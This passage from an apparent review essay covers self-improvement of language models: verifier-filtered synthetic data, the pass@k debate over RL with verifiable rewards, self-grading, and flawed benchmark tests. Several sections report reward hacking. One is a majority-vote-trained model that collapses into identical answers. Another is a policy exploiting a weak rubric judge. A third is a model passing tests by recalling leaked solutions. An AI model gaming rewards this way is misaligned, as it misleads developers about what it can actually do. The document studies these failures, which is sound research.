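where $\hat\theta_k$ is the current estimate, $\eta$ is noise from the finite sample, and $T$ is the average effect of filtering and refitting. Without a verifier, $T$ leaves the estimate where it is, and only the noise moves it. That is the bell curve's situation. With a verifier, $T$ brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so repeating it leads to a single point, which is the verifier's own estimate. If the number of accepted samples grows from round to round, the noise dies away too.

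In the example, the model ends at 5,100, which is closer to the true figure of 5,000 than its starting point of 5,300. If it had started at 4,980, the same verifier would have made it worse. A stricter verifier would only bring the model to the same 5,100 faster. A perfect verifier, with an estimate of exactly 5,000, would eventually bring the model to the true figure. This would take more than one round even with unlimited samples, because the accepted sales would still average somewhere between the model's figure and the verifier's.

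Early gains can therefore be misleading. A model trained on little data has a lot of random error, and even a mediocre verifier can remove much of it. The verifier's bias becomes visible only later, when performance levels off or begins to fall. For a language model, this bias might come from flawed tests that reward incorrect programs.

The paper also tested the theory on two neural networks. One generated handwritten digits and started from 500 real images. The verifier, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic 10 percent of the images of each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, quality fell severely.

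The strong verifier in this test had trained on all 60,000 real images. The generator had seen only 500 of them, but it got access to the rest through the verifier's choices. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline, as the theory predicts. The other network, a language model with 135 million parameters, wrote summaries of news articles, and the filter kept the 12.5 percent that shared the most words with summaries people had written. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a copy trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its initial score. Both filters relied on images or summaries that people had made, so neither test shows that a model can improve without human data.

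### When stricter checking makes things worse

Stricter checking does not always help, even when the verifier is always right, as Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. In their analysis, a regression model estimated from real data generates answers with added noise. The verifier accepts any answer within a distance $\delta$ of the true value, and the model retrains on the accepted answers.

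The added noise gives the verifier a range of answers to choose from. A model with almost no noise gives nearly the same answer to a question every time. A strict verifier then accepts mainly answers to questions the model already handled well, and the model improves little when retrained on them. With more noise, some answers to the hard questions are close to correct. Too much noise makes good answers rare and retraining unreliable, so an intermediate level works best. The noise plays a similar role to sampling temperature in a language model.

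When retraining updates every coefficient and enough samples pass the acceptance threshold $\delta$, the error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\delta$ is smaller than $\tilde\sigma$. Halving the threshold reduces that error about sixteenfold but also halves the number of accepted samples. Over repeated rounds, the effect of the initial error shrinks geometrically.

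Many developers save computing power by fine-tuning only some of a model's weights, which changes the result. Errors in the frozen weights still affect the generated answers, and retraining cannot correct them. These errors act as noise when the other weights are trained, and some of that noise remains however strict the verifier is. A tighter threshold leaves fewer samples to average it out. Sheen and Zhou find that as the threshold tightens, the error on new questions first falls and then rises.

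These results assume a verifier that can compare each answer with the exact truth, so they show which difficulties remain when the verifier is unbiased. They also concern linear regression, and nobody has derived similar formulas for a large language model. But they suggest that a developer should measure how many answers a filter accepts, and on which questions, as well as how many accepted answers are correct.

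### Two comparisons of closed and checked loops

Zenil and colleagues ran a small experiment that isolates the effect of outside information. They chose 48 target rules from a collection of 11,250 short programs that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first 8 bits of a target's sequence and had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed version, the learner picked the most promising rule each round, used it to predict another bit, and added the prediction to its evidence. In another version, it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit each round.

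They then tested each learner on 64 further bits, where guessing would get half right. The closed loop scored 0.538, about where it had started, and found the exact rule for one of the 48 targets. The learner given random outside bits scored 0.990 and found 42 of the 48 rules. A learner that requested the bit it was least certain about found all 48, in about five rounds on average instead of seven. Every learner was perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted, so consistency could not show which had found the right rule.

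The experiment clearly demonstrates a fairly narrow point. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits of information, so a learner that starts with 8 bits and receives no more usually can't do it. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and its "verifier" supplied correct answers, whereas a program's tests would only accept or reject an attempt.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested filters on a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school math problems, trained on the solutions a filter kept, and repeated this for five rounds. Without a filter, it trained on one randomly chosen solution per problem. A simple filter kept every solution with the right final answer. A stricter one also recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed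 without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. A majority-vote filter kept solutions that matched the model's most common answer, without using an answer key.

The model initially solved 80.5 percent of the test problems. The table gives the results. Self-BLEU measures repetitiveness as the overlap in wording between different solutions to the same problem.

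| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 | Self-BLEU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,473 | 73.2% | 0.64 |
| Majority vote | 47,561 | 85.1% | 0.40 |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 85.8% | 0.41 |
| Right answer and step checks | 30,983 | 91.0% | 0.35 |

Self-BLEU, a measure of repetitiveness, was 0.30 to 0.32 for all four versions after the first round. The unfiltered model's solutions then became twice as repetitive, while those of the model with step checks hardly changed. The unfiltered model's accuracy rose to 82.1 percent in the first round and then fell. Sharpening could explain both trends, because the model's solutions were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers more frequent. At first this helps a model that is usually right, but later its most common mistakes also become fixed.

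The unfiltered version also had only about a sixth as much training data as the version that kept right answers, so the filter may not explain the whole difference between them. The most interesting comparison doesn't have this problem, because the strictest filter produced the best model from a third fewer solutions than the answer check kept.

The filter mostly removed what Zhang calls lucky guesses. For example, a solution might state that 9 times 5 is 50 and still finish with the correct answer of 45. Among solutions with the right answer, about 16 percent failed the arithmetic check, 13 percent failed the check for unexplained changes and 8 percent failed the check for impossible results. Some failed more than one. The filter is less thorough than the paper's title suggests. It accepts a solution on arithmetic if at least 80 percent of the calculations it can parse are correct, so a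 solution with one wrong calculation out of five can still pass. About a fifth of the solutions contained no calculation it could parse, and those passed the arithmetic check automatically.

The results come from a single author and one small model, and repeated tests of the same model differed by one or two points. The test cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens, a tight limit for a model designed to reason at length, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. The five-point lead over the answer check is large enough to take seriously, but it needs replication. Every version except the majority vote and the unfiltered one also relied on a human-written answer key.

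The majority vote did almost as well as the answer key. It reached 86.1 percent in the third round, compared with 86.6 percent for the answer key, and both then fell slightly. On a harder set of mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on, the majority vote did better, with 48.0 percent after five rounds compared with 46.2. Since the vote adds no outside information, most of the improvement from checking final answers in this experiment probably came from ability the model already had.

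## Does training on feedback teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

Most of the gain in Zhang's experiment probably came from ability the model already had, and some researchers think the same is true of nearly all reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. If they are right, feedback can make a model more reliable, but improvement will stop once training has brought out all the abilities the model learned in pretraining.

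### The training loop and its history

In each round, as in the median example, the model samples several answers, a verifier checks them, and training makes the ones that passed more probable. The updated model then moves on to the next problems. Zhang used the simplest version, rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate only the answers that passed. The method in the median example also makes failed programs less probable. It is a simplified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most recent experiments use.

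An early version, STaR (2022), trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Also in 2022, *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* reported an experiment in which a model wrote both programming puzzles and solutions. A Python interpreter ran the solutions and filtered out the wrong ones. Training on the rest more than doubled the model's accuracy on test puzzles.

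DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drew wide attention to large-scale training of this kind in 2025. Many researchers came to believe that a language model could discover strategies such as checking its own work, much as a Go program discovers new moves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known challenge to this belief.

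### Counting many attempts

Yue and colleagues asked what a model could already do before this training if it had more chances. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, and the samples are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 1 percent of the time has a pass@256 of $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92 percent. If training raises its pass@1 from 1 to 90 percent, someone who looks at one answer per problem will think it has learned to do something new. But training may only have made the model get right on its first try what it could already usually get right within 256 tries.

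An idealised calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose rejection fine-tuning works perfectly on one problem, so that the new model $\pi'$ gives exactly the old model $\pi$'s passing answers, in the same proportions. Then

$$\pi'(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

for every answer $y$ that passes, and zero for every answer that fails. With $p$ at 1 percent, each correct answer becomes 100 times as probable, but one that the old model could never write remains impossible. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, however, so practice on one problem also changes its answers to others. Much of the dispute is about how far that effect reaches.

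The effect can also be harmful. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises that to 60 percent on five of them and lowers it to zero on the other five. Its average pass@1 rises from 1 to 30 percent, but its pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) calls training "sharpening" if it improves pass@1 but does little for pass@k at larger $k$, or lowers it, and "expansion" if pass@k at large $k$ rises as well.

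### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues found sharpening in almost every comparison they made. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

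They also checked whether the two kinds of model solved different problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model could not. The base model also seemed likely to produce solutions like the trained model's, judging by the probability it gave them, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still solved many more problems than its base model as the number of tries grew.

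The idealised calculation doesn't explain why pass@256 should fall, since perfect reweighting never removes a correct answer. Limited sampling is a likely cause. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, all eight answers will be wrong about 96 percent of the time, and the problem then provides no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model use its most common approaches even more often. Drawing 32 answers instead of eight helped slightly. So did sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to restore its variety, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

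Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a similar result with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers also tried a version with three rounds of reinforcement learning. Before each round, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 tries, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above that of the base models. Feedback alone didn't produce this gain, but 20 solutions per round is very little teaching.

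*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of solutions a base model can reach, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, training improves results at every value of $k$.

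Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the correct answers were lucky guesses, and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On the AIME problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six, and the trained model for four out of six. These samples are too small to settle the matter for competition mathematics. But lucky guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

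### Combining skills

Two other papers from 2025 reported gains beyond the base model. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In the other paper, Yuan and co-workers taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld examples of the combination $f(g(x))$. Qu (2026) reports in *Primitives and Paths* that reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and that the skill carried over to new settings.

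Combining existing skills is a more plausible way to gain a new ability than inventing a method from nothing. A person who can multiply and subtract has most of what long division requires, but still has to learn the order of the steps. If feedback can teach such combinations, a model could build many new skills from a fixed set of basic ones.

Qu tested how reliably this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught both operations to three small models until they made almost no mistakes on either. The 150 test problems each required a sequence of two to four operations that included both types. None of the models solved any of them, even with 64 tries per problem.

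Qu then applied reinforcement learning, either straight away or after showing the model 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations. The table gives pass@64 on the test problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
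| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Without combined examples, two of the models never got a reward and learned nothing, although they had mastered both operations. Gemma did learn because, according to the training logs, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and these few successes were enough to start the training. A model therefore needs an occasional complete success as well as the component skills. Feedback can then do more than make existing abilities more reliable, since pass@64 rose a great deal in most of the other cases.

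### Experiments with known pretraining data

Researchers can't easily tell whether an ability is new when only the company that built the model knows what it trained on. Qwen2.5, for example, may have seen thousands of problems similar to those in a test. Several recent studies avoid this by pretraining models from scratch on data the researchers chose.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, this improved pass@1 but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve,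 raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. These gains disappeared when the practice problems were much too hard. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky answers can't explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks resemble much of what a model saw in pretraining, so further training can add little at large $k$. Training expands the range of problems a model can solve when the training problems are at what they call the "edge of competence", where the model sometimes succeeds but not reliably.

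The same researchers also varied the stories in which the word problems were set, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When one kind of story made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's arithmetic to it. With 1 percent, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that story had only two operations. That 1 percent was still a lot of practice, about 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion.

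### How a model finds shorter solutions

Abdulsalam and colleagues designed an experiment that let them check every step a model took. They pretrained a small model on an invented grammar of 20 letters, with rules such as "replace ae with c" and "replace bc with a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to the single letter it came from, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format. An answer could be at most 256 tokens long, and many problems needed more ordinary steps than would fit.

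Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems in 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 tries, although it had practised only on easier ones. It did this by merging steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of going through "bc". Such shortcuts were not in the pretraining data, and they overtook the ordinary steps about 12,500 updates into the training.

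A model that used rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules of the grammar. The difference probably lies in how the two methods treat failures. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four pass, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the passes and nine of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the shortcut, because it appears in half of the answers it keeps. GRPO also counts the failures. If $n$ of $G$ attempts pass, and a habit appears in $k^+$ of the passes and $k^-$ of the failures, GRPO strengthens or weakens the habit according to the sign of

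$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Here the difference is $\tfrac24-\tfrac9{12}=-\tfrac14$, so the shortcut becomes rarer. In this way, a verifier that returns only pass or fail can teach a model something about individual steps.

These problems were hard because of the length limit. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved some of them by ordinary steps, so the experiment mainly shows that feedback can teach shorter methods. Mathematicians do something similar when they turn a long argument into a lemma and use it as a single step in the next proof.

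Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They used unfamiliar symbols, taught the model to remove one component at a time, and then applied GRPO. Given 16 tries per problem, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. It also correctly applied one type of shortcut in seven of nine circuits, although no demonstration had included that shortcut and no training problem had required it. Qwen3's pretraining data very probably included ordinary Boolean algebra, so this is weaker evidence of a new ability than the grammar experiment. Still, it suggests that the model learned more than a list of rewarded strings.

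### What earlier training contributes

Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a billion-parameter model at different stages of pretraining. Pretraining covered 50 billion tokens in total, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2 to 18 percent, and also raised pass@32. When the model first trained on worked solutions to the practice problems, reinforcement learning still improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the worked solutions had already taught the model the methods, so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine them.

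This can't fully explain the earlier findings, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models without a separate stage of training on worked solutions in their mathematics tests. Bansal and colleagues measured only up to 32 tries, and a base model may need hundreds to catch up. Some of their runs on the earliest models produced no improvement, and the figures for those stages leave those runs out.

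Reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did. The effect of feedback still depended heavily on the pretraining text.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, test most directly whether feedback can make up for missing text. They filtered a web collection down to 88 billion tokens of text suitable for American elementary schools and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model said this was a cat with two faces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved the model's results within the elementary curriculum but only modestly beyond it. A model of the same size, pretrained on unfiltered text, improved much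 more on advanced problems after the same procedure. Including advanced problems in the practice set made no difference to the elementary-school model.

One reason may be that advanced mathematics depends partly on conventions, such as what a symbol means, which a model can't deduce, just as it can't deduce the gender of a French noun. Li, Zeller and colleagues tested only certain amounts of training, and a carefully graded series of problems might have improved the model further. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that practice on problems with checked answers can easily replace training on text the model has never seen.

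### When a rare ability counts as new

A language model normally gives every possible string some probability, however small. In that sense, a base model could already write any proof or program, and training could not add one. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually find a correct solution, and they limit their claim to realistic numbers of tries, such as 128 or 1,024. By the same standard, a solution that never turns up in that many tries before training but often does afterwards should count as new in practice.

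If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it will succeed in 36 percent of attempts. Before training, the model could sometimes get each step right but would almost never complete the proof, so whether training taught it the proof or brought it out is mostly a matter of definition.

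Measurements at large $k$ can also miss rare successes. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be fairly confident only that its chance of success is below about 0.3 percent. Some abilities that look new in these studies may therefore have appeared once in a few thousand tries before training. This matters more for explaining where an ability came from than for using the model.

The distinction between teaching new abilities and bringing out old ones also matters less if gains accumulate. Suppose a model solves one problem once in 100 tries and a harder one once in a million. It can learn from the easier problem right away, but it almost never gets a reward on the harder one. If practice on the easier problem raises its success rate on the harder one to 1 in 100, the next round of training can use the harder problem too. Comparing each trained model with the one before it might show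 only more reliable success on problems the earlier model could already sometimes solve, even though the final model solves problems that the original would never have solved in practice.

Some evidence suggests that practice carries over in this way. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model could not learn one machine-learning task by practising only that task, but could when it also practised two others. They also created new exercises by having a model improve its earlier attempts. Their method favours attempts whose revisions vary most in quality, since the model can learn most from those. The trained models could keep improving an answer for more steps than they had typically taken in training.

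Such progress can continue only if each new problem is close enough to what the model can already do. In Qu's experiment, two models that had mastered two operations still needed worked examples to learn to perform them in sequence, although the step looked very small. If people or stronger models have to supply such examples whenever this happens, the loop still depends on outside data, though perhaps not much. The alternative is for the model to invent intermediate problems itself.

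## What happens where no reliable outside check exists?

A model that invents its own problems still needs a way to mark its answers. The experiments on new and old abilities used mathematics, code and invented puzzles, where a program can mark the answers. Most questions people ask have no such program, so the case for replacing human data depends partly on how much a model can improve without one.

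### Checks in different fields

Formal proofs and games have exact checks that usually take seconds or less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists code, and factual questions that a database can answer, among the fields suited to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But an exact check covers only what somebody has formalized. If a mathematician mistranslates a conjecture for a proof checker, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

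Software tests are a partial check. A program that finds the correct median for each of a dozen test lists may still crash on an empty list or take an hour on a long one.

In medicine and engineering, reality supplies a verdict, but often slowly. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that self-improvement can go no faster than the slowest physical test it depends on, and that developers are running out of outside confirmation that text is true, rather than text itself. They recommend commerce as a source of feedback, because a shipment either arrives or doesn't. (Both work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces.)

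Real outcomes are also noisy. Ding and Wang describe a program that makes a purchase in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If the outside systems respond correctly 90 percent of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the purchase succeeds only $0.9^6$, or about 53 percent, of the time. A model that made every decision correctly would still get a failing mark almost half the time.

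Law, strategy and philosophy offer even less feedback to learn from. The outcome of a case doesn't reliably show whether a legal argument was good. A company can see how its strategy turned out, but not how another would have. In philosophy, there may be no event that would settle a dispute. A program can confirm that a cited case exists or that a conclusion follows from its premises, but these checks don't establish that the argument is good.

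Many tasks combine several of these checks. A doctor can recalculate a dose immediately, then measure its effect on blood pressure within weeks and on survival after years. The patient decides whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects.

### The generation-verification gap

Without an outside check, a model can still grade its own answers. This can improve the model if it judges answers better than it produces them.

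Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. It then marks its own answers, accepting 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are right. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as this gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

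Here $J(f)$ is the accuracy of the model $f$ that writes the answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the accuracy of the answers that the verifier $g$ accepts. When a model marks its own work, $f$ and $g$ are the same. The gap in the example is 24 points, and a model that imitated the accepted answers perfectly would be right 64 percent of the time. If the model had accepted wrong answers at the same 80 percent rate as right ones, the gap would be zero.

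Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of marking their own work. For larger models, the researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement (24 out of 60 points in the example). With the most stable marking methods, this share rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

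The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 percent correctly, and marking its own answers improved this by less than one point. On small Sudoku puzzles, a model of the same size improved from 9 to 26 percent, while smaller models gained almost nothing. The smaller models' result is surprising because checking a finished Sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers. But a check that is easy in principle isn't useful if the model can't carry it out reliably.

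Song and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. Stronger verifiers produced a larger gap, but the gap shrank when the same verifier marked stronger models, because their mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed verifier will therefore become less useful as the model it marks improves.

Repeating the process didn't help for long. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k fell at large $k$, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better on Sudoku. The trivia result is more likely to hold for newer models, since a model that never learned a fact can't work it out by checking.

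Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify this. They distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one: factual gaps, computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, as when people recognise a great play they could never have written. To study factual gaps, they trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After training on unrelated facts, they remained better at recognising the answers than at producing them.

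This seems to conflict with the trivia result. One likely explanation is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas the models in the trivia test had to judge their own answers. A model that writes a wrong answer will often also rate it as correct.

Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers when asked, but they accepted both the new and old answers as correct. If such a model checked its own training data, it would let outdated facts through.

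### Training on the majority answer

A model can also score its answers by whether they agree, as with Zhang's majority-vote filter. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those that reached the most common answer earned the reward.

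At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three competition tests was about double its earlier level. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the self-trained model reached about three quarters of the other model's final performance, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed.

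After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. Its reward rose sharply at the same time, because the reward was for agreement and 32 identical answers always agree, whether or not they are right. For a model that struggles with the problems, learning to repeat itself may be easier than learning to solve them.

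Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or prevent the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough for this, though it requires a little outside checking. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by how often the model's answers agreed. This worked about as well as training on the whole set with correct answers.

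They also tried fixing the majority answers in advance, using the original model's votes. Training on these fixed answers was stable and worked about as well as updating the votes throughout. This again suggests that most of the gain came from making the model's usual answer more reliable.

The problems in this experiment still came from people. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own mathematics questions. Their method, Crescent, discards questions that are too similar and answers the rest by majority vote. The model then trains on these questions and answers. Sun and colleagues report that this improved its mathematical reasoning without harming its general performance. They also found that the questions and answers taught weaker models more effectively than data from existing methods that expand a set of human-written problems.

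Crescent shows that a pretrained model can improve somewhat with no further human data. But its questions and answers both depend on what the model already knows, so it has no obvious way to avoid the plateau that Song and colleagues found.

### Models that mark other models

For open-ended questions, majority voting rarely works, because good essays differ in wording and even in conclusion. Developers often use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge credits the first and last, the reward is 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such scores directly in reinforcement learning. It describes them as a middle ground between pass-or-fail checks, which give sparse feedback, and step-by-step marking,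 which takes a lot of human work.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works for medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models of the time then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with this panel on 83 percent of the criteria for medical answers, and the stronger judge agreed on 92 percent.

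At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just started to earn credit for. Under the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of these new credits at first and 65 percent by the end of the medical run. The judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. Under the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

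On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The better judge helped a good deal, but both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on roughly the right topic.

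The rubrics had a further problem that even perfect marking wouldn't have solved. Judges that used a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but judges that assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original's. The rubrics listed things an answer should mention, which encouraged the model to mention more. Training therefore made its answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

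The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly compares a training judge with a stronger one, warns that the stronger judge might also make different mistakes as the model's answers change. One way around this problem is to add known biases to a judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so that researchers can watch how the model learns to exploit them during training.

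Judges trained on human ratings are limited by what the raters can recognize. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that non-experts' preferences can't certify that writing is of expert quality. The project used a judge based on expert writing to train a model to write, and found that training distorted simple features such as sentence length and semicolon use. Adding a program that measured these features corrected much of the distortion without affecting the judge's scores. A narrow, partial check had detected a problem that the judge apparently missed.

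### Tests that pass wrong answers and fail right ones

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the main advantage of verifiable rewards is that they don't rely on an error-prone judge, but acknowledges that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Evidence from 2026 suggests this exception matters a lot.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real fault in public software. The tests come from the people who fixed the fault. Three experts independently reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). The share in the full set may be lower because these tasks were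 unusually hard, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16 percent of it.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one of those cases, the original programmers had fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

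A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description left out, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. If developers used these tests for training, they would sometimes reward a model for remembering human text over working out a correct solution independently.

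OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests have the opposite fault and let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while AI systems reviewing the same tasks put the figure at 4.1 percent. AI can evidently help find bad tests, but it missed some that people noticed.

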